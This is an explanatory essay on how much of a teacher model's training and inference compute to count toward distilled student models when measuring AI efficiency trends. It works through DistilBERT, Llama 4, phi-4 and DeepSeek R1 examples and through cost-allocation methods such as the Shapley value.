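# How much teacher-model training compute to charge to distilled models when measuring their efficiency

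## Why a distilled model's training compute understates what it took to make

Distillation makes a small AI model, the student, by training it on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers distil because small models answer faster and cost less to run. Meta, for example, made the smaller models in its Llama 4 family using a much larger teacher called Behemoth. A good student scores close to its teacher on many tests, and its own training run can use a small fraction of the computing used to train the teacher.

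This makes it harder to measure how efficient AI models are. Researchers compare what a model can do with the amount of computation used to train it, and they track how the amount needed for a given capability falls from year to year. If they count only the student's own training run, the student looks very efficient, because most of the computation went into training the teacher. Researchers have to choose how much of the teacher's training to count toward the student's total, and different choices give very different rates of progress.

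### Training compute and the rule of six

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For such models a rule of thumb gives

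training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

often written C ≈ 6ND. The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To make one prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it costs 2N per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves, and which costs about twice as much again. Two and four make six.

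For example, Google trained its language model BERT on batches of 256 sequences for a million steps (Devlin et al., *BERT*, 2018). The sequences were 128 tokens long for 90% of the steps and 512 for the rest, so the model processed about 43 billion tokens, counting repeats. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

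The rule is approximate because Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute that grows with context length, which is small only when the context is modest compared with the model's width. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) dropped the 2N approximation partly for this reason, since it studied small models with long contexts. Some large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N should include only the active parameters.

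If nobody has published the number of training tokens, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved. *Estimation*, a guide to how the research group Epoch AI fills in its database of AI models, puts that share at 30 to 50% for large runs. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing that share.

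### Two kinds of distillation

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token that could come next a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token *a* is exp(*z*ₐ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens, where *z* is a token's logit. In ordinary training, the target is the one token that came next, and training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

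Distillation by matching logits replaces that single right answer with the teacher's whole list of probabilities. The teacher processes the same text as the student, and the loss becomes

−Σ *p*(teacher) × log *p*(student),

summed over the vocabulary. It is lowest when the two lists agree. The student gets more from each token this way. Given the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful…" with the last word hidden, BERT-base puts high probability on "day" and "life" and a little on "future", "story" and "world". A student trained to match that list receives information about all five words at once.

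*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) added a setting called temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count more in the loss. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

In the other kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers, explanations or worked solutions, and the student trains on that text with the ordinary loss. This doesn't require access to the teacher's logits, so a developer can do it with a competitor's model. Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for training on logits and calls the second kind training on synthetic data, but here the word covers both because they raise the same accounting problem. Both require running the teacher. For logits, that means one forward pass per training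 token, or 2 × the teacher's parameters × tokens, which *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) adds to the student's usual 6ND.

### Measuring efficiency gains

If a new training method reaches a certain test score with a third of the compute the old method needed, its compute-efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is the amount the old method would have needed to do as well, which equals the compute actually spent multiplied by that gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method amounts to 3 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP.

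In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues began with an equation that predicts a model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, and replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rates of these two quantities add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They fitted the equation to language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

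Other researchers quote an annual factor instead, and it helps to be able to go back and forth. If the required compute falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* months it stands at *g*^(−*t*/12) of where it began. Setting that equal to one half gives

compute halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months.

A fall of 3× a year means halving every 7.6 months, 10× a year means every 3.6 months, and 60× a year means every 2 months. A halving time of *T* months corresponds to a yearly factor of *g* = 2^(12/*T*), so Ho and colleagues' eight months is about 2.8× a year.

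Many of these estimates rest on a fixed-capability cost curve, which plots the lowest cost of training or running a model of a given capability over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown produced an early one, using the least compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, that compute had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. They counted the compute for training each network from scratch, so their curve left out no teacher compute.

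Efficiency curves for today's language models come from published records, which leave out teacher compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) sets a threshold score, keeps each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and fits a line through those points. A distilled model is a natural candidate for the next low point because its recorded compute excludes its teacher's. If every model on the curve were missing the same fraction of its compute, the slope would still be correct. The slope is too steep when the first model to reach the threshold had no teacher and the later ones did, which is the order one would expect. If the omission made a real fall of 3× a year look like 10×, the estimated halving time would drop from 7.6 months to 3.6.

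In the notes to a 2026 explainer on software progress, Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers usually count only the small model's compute and so measure a large efficiency gain. The same notes describe a flaw in effective compute itself. A real improvement in method should let a developer reach the old level of capability with less compute, and also reach a higher level with the most compute available. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach the old level, but it requires a stronger model to copy from, so it does not raise the highest achievable level in the same way.

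Distillation mostly drives catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It contributes less to frontier progress, which is the gain in the best attainable capability that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* accordingly treats training on a rival's outputs as a way for a lab with little compute to catch up, but with little prospect of overtaking.

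The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that fall to distilling ever better frontier models into "mini" versions. Those savings are real for whoever runs the small model, but they do not reflect what it took to make the model.

### DistilBERT and the 3% figure

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), Sanh, Debut and colleagues trained a student with 66 million parameters and half as many layers as its teacher, BERT-base, mainly by matching the teacher's probabilities. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, the student scored 77.0 and the teacher 79.5, which is the source of the claim that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance. That percentage is a little flattering, because ELMo, an older and weaker model, scored 68.7, or 86% of BERT's score. DistilBERT kept about 77% of BERT's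 lead over ELMo.

The compute figure is less reliable. Epoch AI reported in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy team that DistilBERT needed "merely 3% of the compute budget" used for the original BERT. Epoch repeated the figure in its 2026 explainer and interpreted it as a 30- to 40-fold reduction in compute.

Sanh and colleagues do not give the 3% figure. They report that DistilBERT trained on 8 V100 graphics chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compare this with RoBERTa, which took a day on 1,024 V100s, or 24,576 chip-hours. The 3% very probably comes from the ratio of the two, which is 2.9%. But RoBERTa was not DistilBERT's teacher. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu and colleagues used the architecture of the larger BERT, with 355 million parameters, and trained the model on far more text.

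Two training runs offer better comparisons. BERT-base itself took four days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), also cite a run in which the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a BERT model on 64 V100 GPUs in 79.2 hours.

| Training run | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours as a share |
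|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1,024 V100 | 24 | 24,576 | 2.9% |
| BERT, NVIDIA's run | 64 V100 | 79.2 | 5,069 | 14% |
| BERT-base, Google's run | 16 TPU | 96 | 1,536 | 47% |

Neither of the last two rows is a clean comparison. TPUs and V100s differ in speed, and if NVIDIA trained the larger BERT, 14% is too low for BERT-base. Still, 3% looks impossible. Three percent of BERT-base's 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is 8.4 × 10¹⁷, and to do so little work in 720 V100-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 0.25% of their peak half-precision speed. At the 30% that Epoch assumes in a worked example with the same chip, DistilBERT's run comes to almost 10²⁰ FLOP, more than its teacher's. That estimate is probably too high, since Sanh and colleagues do not state the numerical precision they used, and the choice can change the result by a factor of about four. The saving, if there was one, was still far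 less than thirtyfold.

Even a corrected percentage understates the compute needed, because any such ratio treats the student's training run as a replacement for the teacher's. DistilBERT was distilled from BERT-base, so someone starting from nothing would have had to train both models, using more compute than training BERT-base alone.

Besides training the student on BERT-base's outputs, Sanh and colleagues initialized it with every second layer of BERT-base. When they started from random parameters instead, the GLUE score fell by 3.69 points, more than the 2.96 points it fell when they dropped the teacher's probabilities from the training objective. So a good part of the benefit of BERT-base's training reached the student through the copied parameters, and the 720 chip-hours include none of the compute that produced them.

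*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger ratio. It compares an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1 model with Qwen3-235B, which used "nearly 60,000 times more training compute". The student scored 86% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and Qwen3-235B scored 85.7%. Under the 6ND rule, the difference in size explains a factor of 29 at most, so the student must have trained on about 2,000 times fewer tokens. That is plausible for a final round of training on the teacher's text, but not for the whole training of a capable language model, and the student began as an already trained Qwen3 model. The ratio therefore seems to leave out the student's own earlier training as well as the teacher's. Epoch's database includes a base model's pretraining compute in the total. If the student's base model had trained on as many tokens as Qwen3-235B, that convention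 would reduce the ratio to 29 or less, even without counting any of the teacher's compute.

### Three possible charges

The zero charge counts only the student's training run. The marginal charge adds the compute that nobody would have spent without this student, mainly to run the teacher to produce the student's training targets. The average charge also adds an equal or usage-weighted share of the teacher's training compute. When the teacher has only one student, the average charge equals the full charge.

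For DistilBERT, the choice between the marginal and the average charge depends on how many ways to split BERT-base's training compute of 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An equal share would be the whole amount if DistilBERT were the only user, but it could be tiny because Google released BERT for anyone to use and many people did.

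## Listing all the compute behind a distilled model

Dividing a teacher's compute among its students first requires a complete list of the compute behind each student. Most of that compute goes to training the student, running the teacher to produce the student's targets, and training the teacher. Epoch AI lists the same three uses in its essay with Google DeepMind's policy team, and notes that current policies typically count only the student's training run.

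### Equation 9

Busbridge and colleagues put the three items into one formula, Equation 9 of their paper:

total FLOP ≈ 3*F*(*N*ₛ)*D*ₛ + *F*(*N*ₜ) × [δ(logits) × *D*ₛ + δ(training) × 3*D*ₜ]

*N* and *D* are again parameters and training tokens, with the subscript s for the student and t for the teacher. *F*(*N*) is the compute for one forward pass on one token in a model with *N* parameters, which is about 2*N*. Busbridge and colleagues use a slightly larger expression, 2*N*(1 + *c*₁*N*^(−1/3) + *c*₂*N*^(−2/3)), whose extra terms shrink as the model grows. The calculations below use 2*N*.

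The first term, 3*F*(*N*ₛ)*D*ₛ, is the compute used to train the student. The 3 is there because the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Each layer does one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass, one to compute how to change its parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. A forward pass is therefore a third of a training step, and substituting 2*N* for *F* gives the familiar 6*ND*.

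The second term, *F*(*N*ₜ)*D*ₛ, is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text. It has no factor of 3 because the teacher's parameters stay fixed, so the teacher needs no backward pass. The third term, 3*F*(*N*ₜ)*D*ₜ, is the compute used to train the teacher on its own *D*ₜ tokens.

The two δ's are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each kind of teacher compute to include. Setting both to 0 counts only the student's run, which is the zero charge. Setting only δ(logits) to 1 adds the compute used to run the teacher, which suits a teacher that already exists or that its developer also wants for other uses. Setting only δ(training) to 1 suits a developer who trains a teacher and then stores its logits for so many students that the compute used to produce them is negligible per student. Setting both to 1 charges all of the teacher's compute to a single student.

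The equation leaves out trial runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would include them, because developers often train several versions and keep the best. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, would leave out discarded runs on the grounds that they advance the field in general rather than one model. Undistilled models have trial runs too, so the choice probably affects each model's total more than it affects the comparison between distilled and undistilled models.

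The equation also assumes that the student starts from random parameters. For students that don't, such as DistilBERT, the compute used to train the starting parameters also belongs on the list.

### A fictional teacher and student

In a fictional example, a developer trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters, then distils it into a student with 8 billion by matching logits on every token. A year earlier, another developer had reached the student's level of capability with a 70-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher. All three models use every parameter for every token.

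| Item | Parameters | Tokens | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher for logits | 400 billion | 2 trillion | 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the student | 8 billion | 2 trillion | 6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Training the earlier model, without a teacher | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6*ND* | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

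The student's own training run took 66 times less compute than the earlier model's, but it is only about 0.25% of the compute behind the student. Computing the teacher's logits makes up another 4%, and training the teacher makes up the remaining 95% or so.

Developers train teachers this large because they have other uses for them. One small student wouldn't justify a teacher of that size. When Busbridge and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between a teacher and a single student, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

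### The cost of running the teacher

Dividing the cost of the logits by the cost of the student's training gives

2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ / 6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ = *N*ₜ / (3*N*ₛ).

The number of tokens cancels, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two models. Running a teacher three times the student's size takes as much compute as training the student. In the fictional example, running the teacher takes 400 / 24, or about 17, times as much compute as training the student.

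The same arithmetic applies whenever a fixed model scores text for a model in training. In one stage of training Tülu 405B, the research institute Ai2 taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, using a fixed copy of it for comparison. Erben and colleagues count 6*ND* for the training and 2*ND* for the fixed copy, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total on 150 million tokens. Because the two models are the same size, running the fixed copy takes a third as much compute as the training.

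As with training compute, only active parameters count. Meta's Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters in total but uses 288 billion for each token. Using the total in the formula would overstate the compute needed to run it by a factor of about seven.

A developer can reduce teacher compute by storing the logits and reusing them, but they take up a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, the full lists for 2 trillion tokens would fill about 400 petabytes. Google's report on its Gemma 3 models describes sampling 256 logits per token instead. If each value and its position in the vocabulary together take six bytes, the total would fall to about three petabytes. Sampling saves no teacher compute by itself, because the teacher still has to make the full forward pass.

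Storing logits saves compute when several students train on the same text. If five students used the fictional teacher's stored logits, each one's share would fall from 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.2 × 10²³, or 3.3 times the compute used to train the student itself. Stored logits aren't enough if the student also has to match the teacher's internal activations. In that case, according to the guide to MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, the developer has to run the teacher at every step.

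Having the teacher write text can cost much less, because a student may need only a few billion tokens of it. If the teacher processes *G* tokens and the student trains on *D*ₛ, the ratio becomes

*N*ₜ / (3*N*ₛ) × *G* / *D*ₛ.

Suppose the fictional teacher wrote 4 billion tokens for the last stage of the student's training, and the rest of the 2 trillion came from ordinary text. Writing those 4 billion tokens would take 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is about 3% of the student's training compute and 1/500 of the compute needed for the logits.

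This counts only the text the developer keeps. If the developer throws away three answers for every one it uses, generating the text takes four times as much compute. Generating text also takes more chip time per FLOP than scoring finished text, because the teacher produces tokens one after another.

On-policy distillation combines the two approaches: the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. The full ratio of *N*ₜ / (3*N*ₛ) applies again to every token the student trains on this way, and generating the text adds another third of the student's training compute. Storing the logits saves little compute, because the student generates different text as it learns.

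### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek used little compute to generate training examples for the students of its reasoning model R1. It used 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in all. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating those tokens took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the largest Qwen student, which has 32 billion parameters, took 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one pass over them. By Epoch's estimate, training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten thousand times the compute used to generate the examples. A note in the same essay describes the distillation as training on R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek trained the students on R1's written answers.

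Epoch's April 2026 essay describes a more recent case involving far more text. Anthropic accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, allegedly from at least 10 million exchanges, which could amount to 100 billion tokens. Anthropic does not disclose Claude's size, but generating that much text with the fictional 400-billion-parameter teacher would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter student's whole training run.

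Microsoft's phi-4 also relied on generated text during pretraining. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and names OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but does not show how it reached that figure.

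The 25% figure is at least plausible. Abdin and colleagues list 290 billion unique tokens each of synthetic text and rewritten web pages. If a model processed each of those tokens once, the figure implies a teacher with about 180 billion active parameters. Elsewhere they give a total of about 400 billion synthetic tokens, which would imply 260 billion parameters. The real teacher could be smaller and still fit the 25%, because Microsoft's method also involved writing several answers to the same question, criticising and revising drafts, and discarding some results. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders can't check whether the figure is right.

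Microsoft used less compute to generate text by training on the same text repeatedly. Phi-4 trained on the synthetic text almost 14 times and the rewritten pages about five times, so 580 billion generated tokens supplied 5.5 trillion tokens of training. If Microsoft had generated fresh text for all 5.5 trillion, the 25% would have become roughly 240%. Even with this reuse, Epoch considers phi-4 a relatively extreme case, because so much of its training data was synthetic.

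Meta found another way to save compute on its Llama 4 models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists 17 billion active parameters for the student, Maverick, and 288 billion for the teacher, Behemoth. At those sizes, running the teacher on every token would take 5.6 times as much compute as training the student. Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, so its own training run took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running Behemoth separately to produce the logits would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

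Meta avoided most of the extra compute for running the teacher by training Maverick on Behemoth's outputs while Behemoth was still in training, a method called codistillation. Behemoth's training already required forward passes over its text, and Maverick could learn from the resulting probabilities. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for new data that it added to Maverick's training. The shared passes covered "the majority" of Maverick's data, so the separate ones covered less than half and used less than 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That upper limit is still almost three times the compute used to train Maverick itself.

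The published chip time for Llama 4 leaves out Behemoth. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, lists 2.38 million GPU-hours for Maverick and 5 million for Scout. Maverick's own training would account for all of its hours at about 260 trillion FLOP per second per chip, an ordinary speed for the H100 chips Meta used. Meta reports 390 trillion FLOP per second per chip for Behemoth. If Behemoth trained on the 30 trillion tokens in Meta's data mixture, its training took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 37 million GPU-hours at that speed, five times the total for the two smaller models.

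Other developers start the student from a cut-down copy of the teacher, as Sanh and colleagues did with DistilBERT. NVIDIA made an 8-billion-parameter Minitron model by pruning (removing parts of) a 15-billion-parameter model, then distilling the original into the smaller model. Busbridge and colleagues cite Minitron, Google's Gemma and Apple's AFM as families in which distillation produced better models than ordinary pretraining did. NVIDIA used about 94 billion tokens for the distillation. Running the teacher on them took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and training the student took 4.5 × 10²¹, together about 1% of the compute NVIDIA had used to train the teacher on 8 trillion tokens. The student needed so little compute because it started with parameters from that earlier training.

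The small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family also had extensive training before their final round of distillation. Alibaba's technical report lists 1,800 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation of the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successes and failures. This tenfold saving applies only to the last stage. Even if the GPUs were H100s running at their full speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 1,800 hours would come to 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 250 times as much.

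Listing a teacher's training can count the same compute twice if the teacher was built from the student's base model. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, and V3 then learned from R1. Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for leaving R1 out of V3's reported cost of less than $6 million, and conclude that the actual cost was much greater. The figure does omit R1's additional training, but adding all of R1's training would count the base model twice. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for the related model R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. If the version of R1 that taught V3 was similar, the missing compute is closer to 20% of V3's total than to a multiple of it.

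### What Epoch AI's database counts

Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere use Epoch's database of AI models to study trends in compute. *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, defines a model's training compute as the compute used for pretraining and fine-tuning. Epoch includes the compute used to train any base model but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, as a note in the essay with Google DeepMind confirms. The database has a field for the base model, which Epoch has filled in for 709 of 3,731 models, but the guide lists no field for a teacher model.

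Under these rules, the fictional student's entry would be 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. If the student had started as a pruned copy of the teacher, the teacher would presumably count as its base model, and the entry would rise to more than 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The convention counts a teacher's training when the student inherits its parameters, but not when the student learns from its outputs.

The entry can also change with how the compute is estimated. Counting operations from the student's parameters and tokens gives 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. An estimate from chip-hours includes whatever else ran on those chips. If the developer ran the teacher alongside the student on the same cluster and reported the total hours, the chip-hour estimate would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 18 times as much for the same training run.

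Erben and colleagues propose a different rule for the EU AI Act. They would count the compute used to run a fixed teacher for its probabilities, but not the compute used to generate reusable text. They reason that developers can easily reuse text for another model, while a teacher's outputs during distillation are specific to one student. Stored logits don't fit that distinction well, since several students can share them. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count.

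How much an omission matters depends on how precise the records are. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 31. The 25% missing from phi-4's total is well within the smallest margin. For the fictional student, adding the logits multiplies the total by almost 18, and adding both the logits and the teacher's training multiplies it by nearly 400, far beyond even the margin for speculative estimates.

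## Three ways to charge the teacher's training to its students

*S* is the compute used to train the student, *R* is the compute used to run the teacher to produce the student's targets, and *T* is the compute used to train the teacher. In the fictional example, *S* is 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, *R* is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and *T* is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives the usual formula for each charge. The average charge divides *T* equally among *n* students.

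| Charge | Formula | Weight on running the teacher | Weight on training the teacher | FLOP | Multiple of the zero charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *S* | 0 | 0 | 9.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Marginal | *S* + *R* | 1 | 0 | 1.70 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Average, 50 students | *S* + *R* + *T*/50 | 1 | 1/50 | 2.42 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| Average, 10 students | *S* + *R* + *T*/10 | 1 | 1/10 | 5.30 × 10²⁴ | 55 |
| Full | *S* + *R* + *T* | 1 | 1 | 3.77 × 10²⁵ | 393 |

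The weights are the two δ's in Equation 9. Busbridge and colleagues call the zero charge the "best case", the marginal charge "teacher inference", and the full charge "teacher pretraining + inference". Setting the training weight to 1/*n* gives the average charge, which is not one of their four scenarios.

Their other scenario, "teacher pretraining", includes all of *T* and none of *R*, for a total of 3.61 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This makes little sense as a charge on one student, because if enough students share the stored logits to make each one's part negligible, they can share the teacher's training too. If 50 students shared both equally, each would be charged about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of the 50-student figure in the table.

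### The case for each charge

The zero charge is the easiest to calculate, since it requires only the student's parameter and token counts. It also matches the compute a developer uses when someone else has already published the teacher's outputs. Its main fault is that it can leave out compute used only for this student. The fictional developer, for example, ran the teacher on those 2 trillion tokens only to train this student.

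The marginal charge corrects that, and it is the right figure for deciding whether to make one more student from an existing teacher. Its main fault is that it charges no student for the teacher's training. The marginal charges for fifty students add up to 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer used 1.21 × 10²⁶ on the whole family. The missing 3.6 × 10²⁵ doesn't matter in a database that lists the teacher as a separate model, but it does when researchers compare the student with an older model that had no teacher.

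The full charge covers all the compute that a developer starting from nothing would need to produce one student. When there are more students, it counts the teacher's training again for each one. For fifty students, the full charges total 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 16 times the compute the developer used.

The average charge gives the correct sum when the students are the teacher's only users (50 × 2.42 × 10²⁴ = 1.21 × 10²⁶). But it depends on the number of students, which is hard to establish and keeps changing.

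Environmental researchers have a similar problem with recycled materials. When steel from one product goes into another, they must decide how much of the pollution from making the steel to assign to the later product. *Modeling recycling in life cycle assessment* (Ekvall, Björklund and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve methods and noted that researchers had debated the choice since the early 1990s without reaching a consensus.

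The simplest of the twelve, simple cut-off, works much like the marginal charge. In their example, making new material causes 12 units of environmental damage, each round of recycling causes 4, and final disposal causes 6. Three products use the material in turn. The first is assigned all 12 units from making the material, the second 4 for recycling, and the last 10 for recycling and disposal. If training the teacher corresponds to making the material, then running the teacher corresponds to recycling it, and the zero charge is more lenient than simple cut-off because it leaves out the running as well as the training. Other methods assign part of the original damage to later products, as the average charge does with the teacher's training.

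Ekvall and colleagues also looked at what each method encourages. Simple cut-off favours recycled material whenever recycling does less damage than making new material. The marginal charge similarly favours distillation whenever *S* + *R* is less than the compute for training without a teacher, however much compute went into the teacher. The comparison with recycling is limited because a teacher can have any number of students at once and does not wear out, while a tonne of steel can be in only one product at a time.

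### When the teacher's training is itself marginal

The marginal charge usually leaves out *T* because the teacher would have existed anyway. But if a developer trains the 400-billion-parameter model only to distil it into a single student, the developer would not have trained the teacher without that student. All of *T* is then marginal, so the marginal charge equals the full charge.

If the developer makes 50 students from this teacher, leaving out any one of them saves only 1.70 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the other 49 still need the teacher. Leaving out all 50 also saves the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher's training is therefore part of the marginal compute of the group, but not of any single student.

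Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, describe the same situation with three towns that could share a water supply costing $10.6 million. Adding each town to the other two costs an extra $5.3 million, $2.6 million and $0.3 million. These add up to $8.2 million, leaving $2.4 million that no single town causes. They apply the principle that every group of users, not just every individual user, should pay at least the cost it adds. By that principle, the 50 students together should bear all 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a teacher built only for them, but the extra teacher compute each student requires doesn't determine how to divide that total.

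Most large teachers probably have customers too. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, distinguishes between a main product, which drives the whole process through demand for it, and a by-product, which does not. If a teacher is built for customers, its students are by-products, and none of *T* is marginal to them. Ekvall calls these idealized cases and notes that a single product rarely drives a process on its own. For example, a developer might have trained a 300-billion-parameter model for its customers but chosen 400 billion to get better students. On 15 trillion tokens, the larger size takes an extra 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only that extra compute is marginal to the students, and dividing it among 50 of them gives 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP each.

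The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. Ekvall separates short-term effects, which change only how much people use existing equipment, from long-term effects, which change how much equipment they build. Lighting one house has a tiny chance of causing someone to build a power plant. Multiplying that chance by the size of the plant gives about one kilowatt-hour of new yearly capacity for each kilowatt-hour of yearly use.

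The same reasoning applies to teachers. If developers train one new teacher for every 50 students they plan, an additional student has about a 1-in-50 chance of making another teacher worthwhile. The expected extra compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵ / 50, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which equals the student's share under the average charge. So the marginal and average charges can agree in the long run. In practice, nobody knows that chance, and Ekvall similarly doubts that we can ever know the real effects of a small change in electricity use.

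### Why an equal share is the Shapley value

A mathematical argument for splitting *T* equally uses the Shapley value, a method of dividing a joint gain or cost. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. When a cost is divided this way, each user is charged the amount it adds to the cost when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Epoch AI has used Shapley values to divide progress in image classification among compute (about 45%), better algorithms (45%) and more data (10%).

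Any one student is enough to make the teacher necessary, and further students do not require a second teacher. The cost of the teacher's training for a group of students is therefore

*c*(group) = *T* if the group contains at least one student, and 0 if it is empty.

Whichever student arrives first adds *T*, and the others add nothing. Each of the *n* students is first in 1/*n* of the possible orders, so its expected charge is

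(1/*n*) × *T* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × 0 = *T*/*n*.

Three students can be ordered in six ways. Each student is first in two of them, so on average it is charged a third of *T*, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If students don't share logits, a student's *S* and *R* are the same wherever it comes in the order, so it is charged for both in full. For *n* students, the average charge is *S* + *R* + *T*/*n*.

The same result follows from the axioms that define the Shapley value, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* gives as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the charges add up to the total compute and that a student whose presence never changes the compute required is charged nothing. Symmetry means that the students' names don't matter, so students that affect the compute in the same way get the same charge. Linearity lets us divide *T* separately from each student's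 own compute and then add the results.

The marginal and full charges come from fixing the order in which users arrive instead of averaging over orders. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, calls rules that fix the order priority rules. Under them, each user pays for whatever is missing when it arrives. If the teacher's customers come first, they are charged for its training, and every student bears only the marginal charge. A student that comes first bears the full charge.

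The argument for equal shares is weaker when the order is known, as it often is. If a developer trained the teacher for customers and only later decided to distil it, there is little reason to average over orders in which the students came first. Averaging is more convincing when the developer planned the students from the start.

Students may also need different amounts of teacher training. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, solved this kind of problem for costs where a group needs only as much as its largest member. The usual example is an airport. Large planes need a long runway, and small planes can use the same runway at no extra cost. Littlechild and Owen showed that an existing proposal for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. All planes share the cost of the runway that the smallest plane needs, all but the smallest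 share the cost of the next stretch, and so on. With users in order of need and *c*ᵢ as the cost of what user *i* needs, Thomson writes user *i*'s share as

*c*₁/*n* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/(*n* − 1) + … + (*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁)/(*n* − *i* + 1).

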